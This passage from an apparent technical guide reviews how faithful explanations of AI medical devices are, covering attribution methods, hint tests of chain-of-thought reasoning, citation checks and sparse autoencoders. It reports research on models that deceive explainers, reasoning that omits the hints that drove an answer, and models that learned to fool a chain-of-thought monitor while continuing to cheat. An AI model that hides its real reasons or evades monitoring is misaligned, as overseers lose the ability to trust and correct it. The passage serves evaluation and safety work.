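Fever scores higher than low blood pressure when the method deletes each phrase, but low blood pressure scores five times as high as fever when the method substitutes neutral text. Both calculations are correct, because deletion compares a phrase with a gap and substitution compares it with an uninformative measurement. A clinician who sees only a bar chart of the scores cannot tell which comparison it shows. A maker that puts such a chart in its technical file should therefore state the replacement text and check whether a reasonable alternative changes the ranking.

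### What changes for a language model

The features of a language model's input are usually its tokens, and the number of subsets doubles with each added token. An input of 20 tokens has about a million subsets, and a short note of 300 tokens has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Nobody can test that many, so every practical method samples subsets or groups tokens into larger units such as sentences.

The formula requires a number, but the model outputs a sequence of tokens. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) generates a new answer from each reduced prompt and measures its similarity to the answer from the full prompt. A second model converts both answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original answer and measures the probability the model assigns to it after some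 of the input has been masked.

The two measures can give different results for the pump. "The highest safe rate is 10 millilitres an hour" and the same sentence with 100 share nearly every word, so a general similarity score may barely change when the dose becomes dangerous. The probability of the original answer would drop if the number changed, but it could also drop if the model preferred to write "the upper limit is 10", which means the same thing. A vendor also may not give customers the probabilities. For a dosing question, a maker could skip both measures and record only whether the rate is correct.

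Deletion also produces texts such as "patient with pressure and three days", which are unlike nearly anything in the training data. The model's response to such fragments may be a poor guide to how it processes a normal note. The explanation method itself creates this distribution shift, which also affects SHAP and LIME on ordinary classifiers.

Sampling can also break the guarantee that Shapley scores add up to the difference in value between the full prompt and the empty one. The guarantee holds because the value of each intermediate subset appears in the sum with both a plus and a minus sign and cancels out. Naudot and colleagues showed that it fails if the software draws a fresh answer each time it needs a value, since two answers to the same reduced prompt can differ. Storing the first answer and reusing it restores the guarantee and saves model calls, though it makes the model look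 more consistent than it is in use. Averaging several answers steadies the scores but does not restore the guarantee.

They compared four variants on prompts that listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the likely disease, with each symptom as one feature. By their cost formulas, ten symptoms would need roughly this many calls:

| Variant | Model calls | Do the scores always add up? |
|---|---|---|
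| All subsets, fresh answers | 10,240 | No |
| All subsets, stored answers | 1,024 | Yes |
| Subsets within a sliding window of three symptoms | 64 | No |
| Remove one symptom at a time | 11 | No |

On OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, the variant with stored answers agreed most consistently with the full Shapley calculation. Removing one symptom at a time gave results that varied with the length of the list, and the sliding window fell in between. The test did not check whether the Shapley values identified the symptoms that mattered. It also covered only one model and only short lists, so it gives little idea of how the shortcuts perform on a ten-page patient record.

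### Newer methods for long inputs

A single score per word hides the effects of combining words. The meaning of "no sign of metastasis", for example, comes almost entirely from the combination. In the first version of the sepsis example, A alone adds 0.40 and B alone adds 0.30, but together they add 0.80. The extra 0.10 comes from the combination, and the Shapley formula splits it equally between A and B.

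*SPEX* (2025) searches for such combinations in long inputs. In one test on a text of 128 sentences, the trio of sentences it ranked as most important was the same one human annotators had marked. But explaining a single output with 100 features takes about 20,000 model runs, according to Butler and colleagues. Their method, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many. It masks random sets of words, records the model's responses, trains a set of small decision trees to imitate those responses, and extracts the important combinations from the trees. This works because important combinations usually contain smaller combinations that matter too.

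Butler and colleagues measure faithfulness by how well an explanation predicts the model's output on new masked versions of the same input. They score this with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Across four datasets, including two question-answering tasks with 8-billion-parameter Llama models, ProxySPEX scored roughly 15% to 25% higher than a linear model with one score per feature. In the earlier SPEX work, SHAP scored below zero on long inputs, worse than guessing the average. These results are good reasons not to use plain SHAP on long documents. But the test inputs were also masked, so a high *R*² does not establish that the explanation holds for natural text.

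Other adaptations answer narrower questions. *TokenShapley* (2025) links individual tokens of a response to the source tokens that support them, whereas earlier tools mostly linked whole sentences. For the pump assistant, this could connect the number 100 to one cell of the adult table. TokenShapley computes its scores with a separate nearest-neighbour model, which looks up similar passages. This makes the calculation fast, but it also makes the scores only indirect evidence of what the language model used.

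*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) deals with vision-language models, which take both images and text and may base their answers on common language patterns while largely ignoring the image. That would be a serious fault in a device that drafts reports from chest X-rays, because a typical report would often be correct even if the model had ignored the X-ray. The paper's Seq2SHAP method trains an explainer on sampled subsets from many examples, so that it can predict the score of every token in a new one. This reduces the computation needed for each new example but adds another trained model, whose errors the maker would have to measure.

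### Explanations that ignore the model, and models that fool explanations

The best-known failures of attribution methods predate today's language models, and some involve techniques other than LIME and SHAP. They still matter because each one gives makers a test they can run or a reason to distrust a persuasive chart.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied heat maps that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until none remained. An explanation of the network should then change completely, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. The team also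 trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and some maps still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the image.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result of the random-weights test depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed the test on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, and it highlighted the right object. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but a map can still look right for reasons unrelated to the model. A firm that rents its language model cannot randomise the weights, but it could run the same attribution method on a different model and check whether the scores are suspiciously similar. Similar scores would not settle the matter, because two good models may also rely on the same words.

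Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest maker could hide what a model does. They built classifiers that decided only by race or gender on real records but relied on harmless decoy features on the artificial records that LIME and SHAP generate. The attack worked because the artificial records were easy to tell apart from real ones. The three datasets covered criminal defendants, US communities and German loan applicants. With one decoy, LIME ranked it first for every test record in two datasets and for 91% in the third. SHAP was harder to fool, but the attack still moved the sensitive feature out of first place in 84% to 100% of records with one decoy and in about 70% with two.

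*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against these attacks. The same gap can also arise by accident, which matters more to an honest device maker. If a model treats altered notes differently from real ones, LIME and SHAP will describe its behaviour on the altered notes. An assessor who receives a SHAP chart from a manufacturer cannot rule out manipulation from the chart alone, and would need access to the model and real test cases.

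### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The team then compared the 11 words that LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods each ranked highest for a model that sorted news sentences by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same rank in both lists.

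The disagreement depended heavily on the kind of data. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images divided into large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The news model was a small network of an older type, so the text figures do not apply directly to current language models. However, Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement increased with the number of features and the complexity of the model, and both are high in language models. In a separate online study, in 86% of responses, practitioners either resolved disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

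*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training the model so that different explanation methods agree more. This would spare users some confusion, but the explanations could still be wrong, since two methods can share a mistake. LIME and SHAP are especially likely to do so because both remove features and fit a linear model to the results.

### What the theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined methods that are complete and linear in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivities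 along a path from the baseline to the input.

A feature can have a SHAP score of zero and still affect a model's predictions, although many people read zero as "this feature makes no difference". Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from body weight alone, and the risk it predicts for a 12 kg child happens to equal the average risk in the baseline. The SHAP score is the difference between the two, so it is zero, yet the predicted risk may rise steeply at 13 kg. Another model could be completely flat around 12 kg and give the same score.

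The theorem generalises this. A user who sees only the scores has to decide which of two behaviours a model has near a given input, for instance whether its output rises or falls with a feature. Sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case chances of a right decision for models with each behaviour. For any decision rule based on the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing by coin toss reaches the same limit. The result assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with very different behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks are, and that the baseline includes cases far from the input. It describes the worst case, so scores could still be informative about the models people actually train.

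Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with ten trained networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at telling whether to raise or lower a feature to increase the output, and at telling whether the output was sensitive to a feature at all. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did better on tabular data, but every method performed close to random guessing on images. The researchers also proved that the sign of the score would be wrong at least a quarter of the time even for a class of very simple curves.

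The theorem concerns features that take a range of values, such as weight or a pixel's brightness. It does not directly cover a phrase that is either present or absent, so it leaves open whether SHAP can rank the phrases in a note. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that single-feature scores fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scores for whole groups can succeed. This supports scoring "no sign of metastasis" as one unit.

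In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva proved that, for some models, even exact Shapley values give an irrelevant feature a higher score than a relevant one, or give a relevant feature a score of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) contains another proof that the ranking can be reversed in this way.

A hypothetical alarm shows how an irrelevant feature can get a nonzero score. The alarm sounds for every infant, and for every adult whose prescription a pharmacist has not checked. When it sounds for an infant whose prescription was checked, the check is irrelevant, because any infant sets off the alarm. If all four combinations of patient and check status are equally common, the alarm sounds in 75% of all cases, 50% of cases with a check and 100% of cases with an infant. The Shapley formula then gives "infant" a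 score of 0.375 and "checked" a score of −0.125.

The score of −0.125 correctly describes how the check shifts the expected output, on average over what else is known, because checks do make the alarm less likely. But someone who wants to know why the alarm sounded for this patient should ignore the check. Much of the dispute over Shapley values arises from these two meanings of "important". A safety investigation usually needs to explain why a particular output occurred, which is the second meaning.

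Defenders argue that Shapley values remain useful where their properties match the purpose. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies Shapley values to language models that classify financial text and shows that they satisfy several conditions drawn from financial expertise. It concludes that users can compare the importance of different features within a model and of the same feature across models, but acknowledges that the calculation requires a lot of computation. Naudot and colleagues also consider Shapley values a reasonable choice, because their principles are well understood and there is some evidence that people find them useful. Neither defence refutes the counterexamples, but these show only that such failures exist, not how common they are in practice.

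Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the model directly, many times. To learn whether the pump assistant accounts for the patient's age, an engineer can change "infant" to "adult" in several hundred realistic questions and count how often the rate changes as it should. The test uses normal sentences and needs no Shapley formula. Its result can go straight into a verification report with an acceptance criterion. SHAP or LIME can still help earlier, when the engineer does not yet know which words to change.

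### OncoFlow in the UK's regulatory sandbox

The most detailed regulatory trial of these methods on a generative product took place in the AI Airlock, where the UK regulator, the MHRA, tests AI medical devices with their makers. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes the product, OncoFlow, which prepares cases for the meetings where cancer specialists agree on a patient's treatment. One part of the system extracts facts such as tumour size from written reports, and another matches them to treatment guidelines.

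The developers expected older text-processing models to be easier to explain and large language models to perform better. They used 9,000 tissue reports and 3,000 radiology reports from breast cancer patients at Barts Health NHS Trust, with clinical labels as the correct answers. They set out to compare a system of hand-written rules, a language model trained further on clinical data, and a hybrid that used the rules for dates and patient details.

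The rules handled dates and numbers but performed poorly overall, because they could not connect findings across reports written in different styles. The best language model set-up extracted the relevant facts with up to 90% accuracy, helped by clinical rules in its prompt. The older, rule-based approach also failed at treatment matching. A language model that first retrieved passages from the guidelines found the relevant European and UK guidance with 92% accuracy and matched drug treatment protocols with 100% accuracy. It still hallucinated at a rate of 3.4% and tended to overgeneralise where the guidelines had gaps.

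These results settle the performance side of the expected trade-off with explainability for this task. The MHRA reports no comparable score for explainability, so that side remains untested. This may not matter much here, because readable rules are of little use to a cancer team if they extract the wrong facts.

Besides its written explainability statement, OncoFlow tried two other kinds of explanation. The developers found a step-by-step account of the reasoning behind each recommendation helpful for tracing errors. Charts made with LIME, SHAP and SHAP's extension SHAP-IQ showed which parts of the clinical text had the most influence. For extraction, SHAP and SHAP-IQ gave the highest ranks to distant metastasis and HER2 status, which guides drug choice. For treatment suggestions, LIME gave the highest ranks to lymph node involvement, the location of suspicious nodes and tumour size.

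Both rankings are plausible, because an oncologist would find them sensible, but the MHRA describes no test of whether they were faithful. Clinicians judged whether the outputs were meaningful and trustworthy, and a wrong ranking that agreed with medical textbooks could have passed that review. The two rankings also cannot confirm each other, because they explain different tasks. A simple check would have been to change the HER2 result in a set of real reports, separately change a supposedly minor item such as which breast was affected, and see which change altered the output more.

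In a survey of 16 clinicians, 15 valued seeing how the model weighted clinical features. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning, and three were satisfied with a brief summary. This is evidence of demand from a small group, not evidence that the charts improved anyone's decisions.

Participants in the MHRA's March 2025 workshop were more cautious about the charts, worrying that statistically important factors might not match clinical reasoning. They suggested comparing several methods and treating agreement as a possible sign of reliability. For OncoFlow, that would mean running LIME and SHAP on the same task with the same replacement text, then adding a check that does not share their assumptions, such as changing the HER2 result directly.

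## Explanations that a model writes about itself

A language model can also explain an answer in ordinary sentences, which most people find easier to read than a SHAP chart. Products do this in three ways. The model states a reason after its answer, writes step-by-step text leading up to it (a chain of thought, as in OncoFlow), or cites documents that the software retrieved. Any of these explanations can be plausible without being faithful.

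### What would make them faithful

The order in which the model writes limits what the text can explain. Let *x* be the question, *a* the answer, *r* a reason and *c* a chain of thought, and let *M*(...) stand for sampling from the model given the text in brackets:

- Reason afterwards: *a* ~ *M*(*x*), then *r* ~ *M*(*x*, *a*)
- Chain of thought: *c* ~ *M*(*x*), then *a* ~ *M*(*x*, *c*)

A reason that a model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. If a nurse asks the pump assistant "Why 100?", the model takes the question and its earlier answer as input and samples a likely continuation token by token, just as it did to produce the number. The resulting reason may still be correct, since some internal values from the first answer can feed into it, but nothing in the procedure checks it against the computation behind that answer.

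A model's explanation of its answer is faithful if the factors it names changed the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which researchers could compare a model's explanation with how it computed the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. It combined a remembered pattern for adding numbers of about that size with a separate calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of adding digits and carrying the one.

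A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the chain can influence the answer. But the model may reach the same answer from the question alone and write steps that make no difference. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain. Suppose the assistant writes: "The patient weighs 4 kg. The infant table applies. The limit is 10."

- Causal relevance: altering a step, for instance to "the adult table applies", can change the answer.
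- Causal dependence: the answer comes from these steps and not from something else, such as a colleague's note that already said 10.
- Completeness: the chain mentions every factor that was critical to the answer. It need not describe every internal computation.
- Soundness: the steps follow proper logic. Barez and colleagues apply this condition loosely, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

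A citation is faithful only if the model used the cited passage, so that a different passage would have led to a different answer. The passage must also support the statement, and a reader can check this without access to the model.

### Planting a hint

The most common test of completeness starts with a question the model has already answered. The tester adds a hint that points to a different, usually wrong, option and asks again. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint very probably caused the switch, so a complete explanation should mention it. The score is the share of switched answers whose explanations mention the hint.

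Barez and colleagues describe an early test from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B even where it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their explanations, the models justified the wrong answers without ever mentioning the position.

Later models write much longer chains of thought because their makers train them to reason before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two such models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

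Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, with 498 questions from general-knowledge and graduate science tests. The answer switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. Overall 69.7% did, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model explained almost none of the difference, but the kind of hint mattered a great deal:

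| Hint | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The two hints with the lowest rates are the ones most likely to occur on a ward. A nurse may well write "you told me 100 this morning" or "the consultant thinks it's 100".

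These percentages depend heavily on the test design. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possibly an update of the model. On the same outputs, a scoring method that searched for keywords before it used other models raised the overall rate to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. Many chains apparently mention the professor but attribute the answer to something else. A device maker that uses such a score as an acceptance criterion has to set the hints and the scoring method before the test.

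Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer shown to the user. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A product that stores only the final answer therefore discards most of the evidence an investigator would want.

The medical results are worse. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When the prompt ended with a hint naming a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but still followed 80% of the wrong hints,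 so disclosing the hint did not make its answers safer.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested a position bias like Turpin's, using three worked examples whose correct answer was always B. It had hardly any effect, with the models wrongly choosing B in only 1% to 2% of cases. Results from 2023 can therefore be out of date in either direction, so a maker needs to test the model version it uses.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether models give the same answer to logically opposite questions and justify it with different arguments. For the pump, a model would fail by answering "yes" to both "Is 10 above the limit?" and "Is 10 within the limit?", with a plausible reason each time. Models trained to reason did better than others but still sometimes failed. A maker can run this check without designing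 any hints.

### An omission is not always a false account

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model runs many computations in parallel, and a short text has to leave most of them out. They tested three small models, two Llama and one Gemma, and at least 80% of the chains were unfaithful by the hint test in every setting. They then applied other tests to the chains that had failed. In one of these tests, they replaced the whole chain with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one setting, so those chains had contributed to the answer even though they left out the hint.

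Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, that chance rose to nearly 90% for the Gemma model after 16 attempts. It stayed below 50% for the Llama models, and it hardly rose for hints hidden in metadata or visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that failing to mention the hint does not by itself prove that a chain is unfaithful, but they do not claim that all chains are faithful.

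A hint can also influence the answer through the chain of thought without being mentioned in it. The consultant's remark may lead the model to write arguments for 100, and those arguments may then lead it to answer 100. The written steps contributed to the answer, but they don't show why the model argued for 100.

This is a good reason not to treat the hint test as a complete measure of faithfulness. The point is less helpful to a device maker, because the nurse reads only one explanation, not 16, and she needed to know about the factor it left out, whatever researchers call the omission.

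### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Hint tests cover one factor that the explanation should mention. A tester can find out whether the written steps affect the answer by editing them and letting the model finish from the edited version. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting chains of thought short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing the text. How much the answer depended on the chain varied greatly from task to task, and it also varied with model size. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which tried to replicate the work on other models, reports that among models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, one with 13 billion depended on its chain more than smaller and larger ones did. Larger models can probably answer more of the questions without writing out any steps.

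*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies the idea to each sentence of a model's reasoning. It tests 16 recent models on judging the sentiment of short texts and on school mathematics, removing each sentence in turn, presenting each sentence alone, and shuffling the order. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing a sentence changed the answer less than 18% of the time. Some models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, depended more on their steps. But models that show their reasoning do not always depend on it. On sentiment, removing a sentence changed the answer only 1.4% of the time in Grok-4's reasoning mode, less often than in the same model without that mode. The test costs one or two dollars per model and task and needs only ordinary paid access, so a firm that rents its model can run it.

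The results are harder to interpret than they look. If the answer stays the same after a step is removed, the model may not have needed the step, or it may have worked it out again without writing it down. If the answer changes, the step may have mattered, or the edited chain may have been unlike anything the model would have written. Barez and colleagues regard telling these explanations apart as an open problem. A chain can also contain an error that doesn't affect the answer. In one of their examples, a model miscalculates a triangle's longest side as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment, so a reviewer who followed the written steps would have reached a different answer.

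### Changing the factor that the explanation names

A tester can edit the question instead of the explanation by changing whichever factor the explanation names, as in the swap of "infant" for "adult". This works equally well whether the model gives its reasons before or after the answer, and it needs no access to the model's hidden text.

Afolabi and colleagues required the three commercial models to support each reasoning step with an exact quotation from the exam question. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. They also report that wrong answers became right at a higher rate than right answers became wrong, which they interpret as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. That comparison is fragile because ChatGPT-5 answered 92% of the questions correctly at the start, so its rate for wrong answers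 is based on about eight questions. Average accuracy still fell slightly for all three models.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) used 150 exam questions to test six other models, including MedGemma, which Google trained on medical text. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one to see whether the answer changed. One question described a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini predicted low parathyroid hormone, a sign of a genetic syndrome, and named five concepts. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the facial abnormalities did not. Three of the five concepts passed the test, for a score of 0.60. The average score across all models and questions was 0.233.

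Correct answers scored lower (0.212) than incorrect ones (0.398), and models that gave the same answer on every run scored lower than models whose answers varied. Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models reach many correct answers by a shortcut and justify them afterwards. The pattern could also have more ordinary explanations. Easy questions often contain several findings that each point to the right diagnosis, so a good doctor would also keep the diagnosis if one were missing. And a model whose answers vary between runs will sometimes change its answer whatever the tester removes. Repeating the unchanged question as a control would separate this noise from a real effect, and removing findings in groups would show whether the answer depends on any of them.

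Both studies therefore show that a named factor was often not necessary by itself, but they do not show that the model ignored it. The test is more conclusive when one factor should decide the answer alone, as age does for the pump's rate. If the assistant names age as its reason but the rate stays at 100 when the patient is changed from an adult to an infant, both the explanation and the infant's rate are wrong.

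All of these medical results come from multiple-choice questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning. It found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal computation.

### Explaining an answer or monitoring a model

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to make a model explainable unless someone also tests whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes the model's computation. Many researchers skip this test. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on chain of thought, and 217 of them based a method or a safety argument on the chain being faithful. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did this.

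Other researchers want a person or a second model to monitor the same chain of thought for misconduct, such as planned sabotage. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a new and fragile opportunity. On a hard enough task, a model has to write down its intermediate steps, so some evidence of what it is doing must appear in the text. The chain can leave out a great deal and still contain enough evidence for the monitor to flag misconduct.

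METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested that claim. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. Some clues were themselves puzzles that the models could not solve without writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the chain of thought plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of solving it. A detector built on OpenAI's o3, which was given the chain of thought but not the clue, caught 99.3% of all clue use and correctly identified 96.2% of the runs without a clue.

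METR counted a chain of thought as faithful if it showed the main steps, even if it said they came from a dream. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues. If one in 1,000 of a product's answers involved real misconduct, a detector with these error rates would raise about 38 false alarms for every true one.

The two camps agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest, and Yoshua Bengio is an author of both position papers. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use chains for monitoring, and METR warns against taking them at face value. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to reasoning that a model can do without writing it down. A model can read a number from a dosing table that way, so METR's result for puzzle clues is weak evidence about whether the pump assistant's chain would reveal the wrong table.

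Monitoring may also become harder. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that recent models can do more without a chain of thought, which casts doubt on the method's future. It also finds that extra training can make chains more informative, but training can make them less informative too. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models lost reward whenever a monitor objected to their chain. The models learned to write harmless-looking text and kept cheating. A device maker that fine-tunes a model should therefore be wary of rewarding it for explanations that reviewers like.

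If a compliance file lists explainability as a risk control, the chain of thought must work as an explanation, because BS/AAMI 34971 calls for the important factors behind a decision. The manufacturer must therefore provide evidence that the chain is faithful for the model version and type of question in the intended use. The file can also list a monitor as a separate protective measure, with its own acceptance criteria for missed cases and false alarms. The monitor's detection rate is not evidence that the explanations are true, and METR's figures for clue use do not apply to wrong doses.

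### Citations and the statements they support

A reader can look up a citation, but this helps with the problem only if the source exists and contains the statement.

*Prompt matters* checked 254 sources that chatbots cited in answers about Peyronie's disease, a urological condition. Of these, 108 (about 43%) were appropriate, 101 did not exist, and 28 existed but lacked the information. Another 16 led to a different source that contained it. The chatbots included Google Bard, which Google has since replaced, so the share of invented sources is probably a poor guide to current products.

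*Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT as a Patient Education Tool*, a smaller check with a better result, found 2 invented references among 30 in answers about prostate cancer. In answers to four questions, one or two citations did not directly support the text. Only three answers attached references to individual statements. The others listed them at the end, so a reviewer cannot tell which source supports a given claim or number.

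The study closest to regulated drafting is *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, in which GPT and Gemini models drafted updates to a lymphoma guideline. Reviewers found 62 errors in the GPT drafts and 36 in the Gemini drafts. GPT invented 12 studies and took the wrong data from a study 15 times. Gemini correctly reported 20 of the 23 trial results it stated explicitly, and GPT 16 of 26. Both models tended to overstate the evidence, for example by describing modest benefits as "practice-changing". A program that checks whether each reference exists would have caught the 12 invented studies, but not the wrong data or the exaggeration, because those citations point to real papers. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warns that false references make an answer seem more legitimate than it is. A real reference beside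 a wrong number may do so even more.

Retrieval, in which software searches a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, should reduce invented sources because the model has real ones to cite, but the model's text may still not follow from those sources. *Component-Level Contributions of Retrieval-Augmented LLM Post-Processing in Streaming Anomaly Detection* measured this kind of support outside medicine, in explanations of unusual sensor readings. On a scale where clearly supported statements score about 0.99, the explanations scored 0.042 with a small model and 0.023 with a large one, and retrieving past cases did not measurably raise the scores.

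Even a correct citation does not show why the model chose that source. If the pump assistant answers 100 for an infant and cites the adult table, the citation passes both checks because the table exists and contains the number, but the answer is still dangerous. The citation does not show whether the model passed over an infant table. Like a log of retrieved documents, it also does not show whether the number came from the cited table at all. A maker can test this by changing the limit from 100 to 90 in a test copy of the table. If the assistant still answers 100 and cites the altered table, the number did not come from that table.

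## Explanations from a model's internal workings

If the pump assistant still answers 100 after an engineer has changed the cited table, the number came from somewhere else, perhaps the nurse's wording or a manual in the training data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such causes inside the model. They record the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, work out what some of them represent, and change them to see whether the answer changes. Their explanations can be wrong, but they are based on the computation itself.

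### Probes, and the trouble with neurons

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information between tokens, for example from "infant" near the start of a question to the position where the model is about to write the rate. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each position using thousands of neurons, units that each output one number. At a given layer and position, the model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, *x*.

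The simplest tool for reading *x* is a probe, a small classifier. To find out whether the assistant registers a patient's age group, an engineer records *x* for several hundred questions about infants and adults, then fits the weights *w* and *b* in

*p*(infant) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *x* + *b*)))

If the probe also sorts new questions correctly, *x* contains the age group. The model may still not use the age group when choosing the rate, so the engineer has to change *x* and see whether the rate changes. A probe is also limited to factors that somebody has thought to look for.

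Examining a model's neurons one by one might reveal factors nobody suspected, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to inputs that seem unrelated. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) states the usual view that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, depending on the context. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

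### Splitting activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites *x* as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. (These features are patterns of internal activity, not parts of the input.) The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and store *x* at one layer.
2. Encode each *x* as a much longer list of feature activations, *f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.
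3. Decode the list into an approximation of the original, *x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d, and adjust both sets of weights until the objective below is as small as possible.
4. Read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "newborn".

In its common form, the objective is

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, so training keeps a feature active only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. The columns of *W*_d have a fixed length of one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns, without changing the reconstruction.

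The penalty shrinks the recorded strengths of features and can erase weak ones. For a single feature with true strength *s* in *x* and no overlap with other features, minimising (*s* − *f*)² + *λf* gives *f* = *s* − *λ*/2, or zero if *s* is smaller than *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.4, the autoencoder records a feature of strength 1 as 0.8 and one of strength 0.15 as zero. Some newer designs reduce the shrinkage by using a penalty that levels off, but weak features, possibly including the patient's age, can still disappear.

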